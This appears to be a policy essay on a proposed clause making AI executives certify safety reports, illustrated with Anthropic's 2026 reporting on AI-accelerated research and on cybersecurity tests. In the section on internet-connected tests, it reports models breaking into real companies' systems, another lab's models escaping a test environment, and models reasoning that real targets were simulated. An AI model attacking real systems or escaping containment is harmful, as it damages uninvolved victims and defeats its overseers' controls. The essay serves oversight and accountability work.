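Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The August report described the position as of 15 July, a week after the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect.

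*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) writes that the public version of the report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

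METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review would therefore have supported a certificate that the risk was low, while one stating that progress had not yet doubled might have been wrong without anyone being able to prove it. METR's own estimate that progress had roughly doubled was for October, and its staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

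The word "expects" could make such a certificate false even if the measured speed was below two. Suppose a company measures 1.9 in July but its planners forecast 2.2 by September. The company would already have met the threshold in July, and the forecast would prove it. Such forecasts exist: METR received some for a future model's metrics, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A drafter would need to specify how far ahead to look, because a developer may expect to double its pace eventually. In early November, Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. None of this shows what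 anyone at Anthropic expected in July.

There would also have been no way to show that anyone knew the threshold had been crossed. Whoever wrote the private version knew only that a crossing was plausible, and writing that doubt down is the opposite of wilful blindness.

The clause would catch a narrower problem. Signatories would have to certify that the public report expressed the same doubts as the full one, and on Brinsa's account it did not. An investigator could establish this by comparing the two documents, and anyone who had read both would have known of the difference. The remaining dispute would be whether the public text made clear that Anthropic had removed something at that point. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That could justify hiding how a company measures its progress, but it is a weak reason to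 publish a firmer conclusion than the private one. No law required Anthropic's executives to certify that the versions matched, so the example illustrates what the clause would cover and does not show that anyone committed an offence.

A signatory in August would also have had a warning from METR (2026), which found in May that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Under a reasonable-steps rule, the signatory would have to show what the company did about this. Anthropic could point to the estimate in the private version and to the internal data it began giving METR on 12 August.

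### The tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which realised that the machines could reach the internet.

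The earliest known incident happened in January. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and found three incidents by the next day. The two victims it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed the intrusions. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months, so a signatory who asked the right question could have found it much earlier.

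| Question before signing | Probable answer at the time | Would it have exposed the connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Were the tests isolated? | Yes, from both companies | No |
| Which company was responsible for isolating them? | Possibly a different answer from each | Perhaps |
| What happened when somebody tried to open an outside website from the test machine? | Nobody had a record of trying | Yes, once somebody tried |
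| Do the network logs show traffic to outside addresses? | Yes, in the affected runs | Yes, but only after the first run |
| How many transcripts has anybody reviewed? | Usually a sample | No, but it would have revealed a gap in the monitoring |

The question about opening a website is the best one because an engineer can answer it in minutes, before a model has done any harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. When outside organisations test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards, it now asks them to verify isolation before every evaluation.

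The clause would have required the certificate to list the check that confirmed each test's isolation. If there had been no check, the signatories would have had to admit this as an exception, and that prospect would probably have led somebody to run one. Signatories who honestly believed a contractor's mistaken record might still have faced a fine if they had never asked who tested the connection.

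A signatory could not mount a defence merely by showing that other developers did not check either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case over a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A connection test costs even less than a radio. Before July, though, few people had seen a test model break into a real company, so the danger was less obvious to a signatory than it is now.

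Anthropic also revised its explanation of why the models had attacked real targets. In July, it thought they had believed the targets were simulated. Its September assessment concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should have avoided such strong claims. An executive who had certified the July explanation would have been shown to be wrong within weeks, despite acting honestly. The clause therefore covers the facts of a test, but not its interpretation. The duty to correct errors would apply to facts such as the fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed.

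### How the clause could fail

| Failure | Sign that it has happened |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | Two verifiers with the same records disagree about whether a statement is true. |
| A signatory chosen to take the blame | The safety officer has never delayed a release, and learns of release dates after others have set them. |
| Sign-off as routine | Successive certificates are nearly identical, with no exceptions or objections. |
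| A regulator unable to check | Every known false certificate came to light through the developer, a journalist or an insider. |
| A developer abroad | The signatory works in a local sales office and cannot open the test logs, or nobody has signed at all. |

An empty list of exceptions is the easiest warning sign to monitor. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a developer that searches its own records will find something to report. Mowshowitz criticized the August report, but he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and was more surprised that the company disclosed them. If a regulator punishes the developer with the longest list, developers will soon submit only short lists.

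Requiring the chief executive's signature makes it harder to use the safety officer as a scapegoat, but a chief executive could still leave all the work to that officer and later claim to have relied on it. The regulator could interview every safety officer who leaves. If several left soon after objecting to a release, that would be a strong sign that safety officers were being held responsible for decisions they had no power to change.

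Checking the certificates is likely to be the weakest point. METR had wide access to Anthropic's data for 11 weeks and still could not rule out that the acceleration was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A regulator could not do that much work on every model every six months, but it could pick a few facts from each certificate, such as whether a test machine was offline, and check them itself.

The clause would have little effect on a developer with no staff or assets in the country. The law could require a valid certificate to sell access to a model there, which would give a foreign company that wants customers a reason to sign. This requirement would not stop people from downloading a model that the developer gives away.
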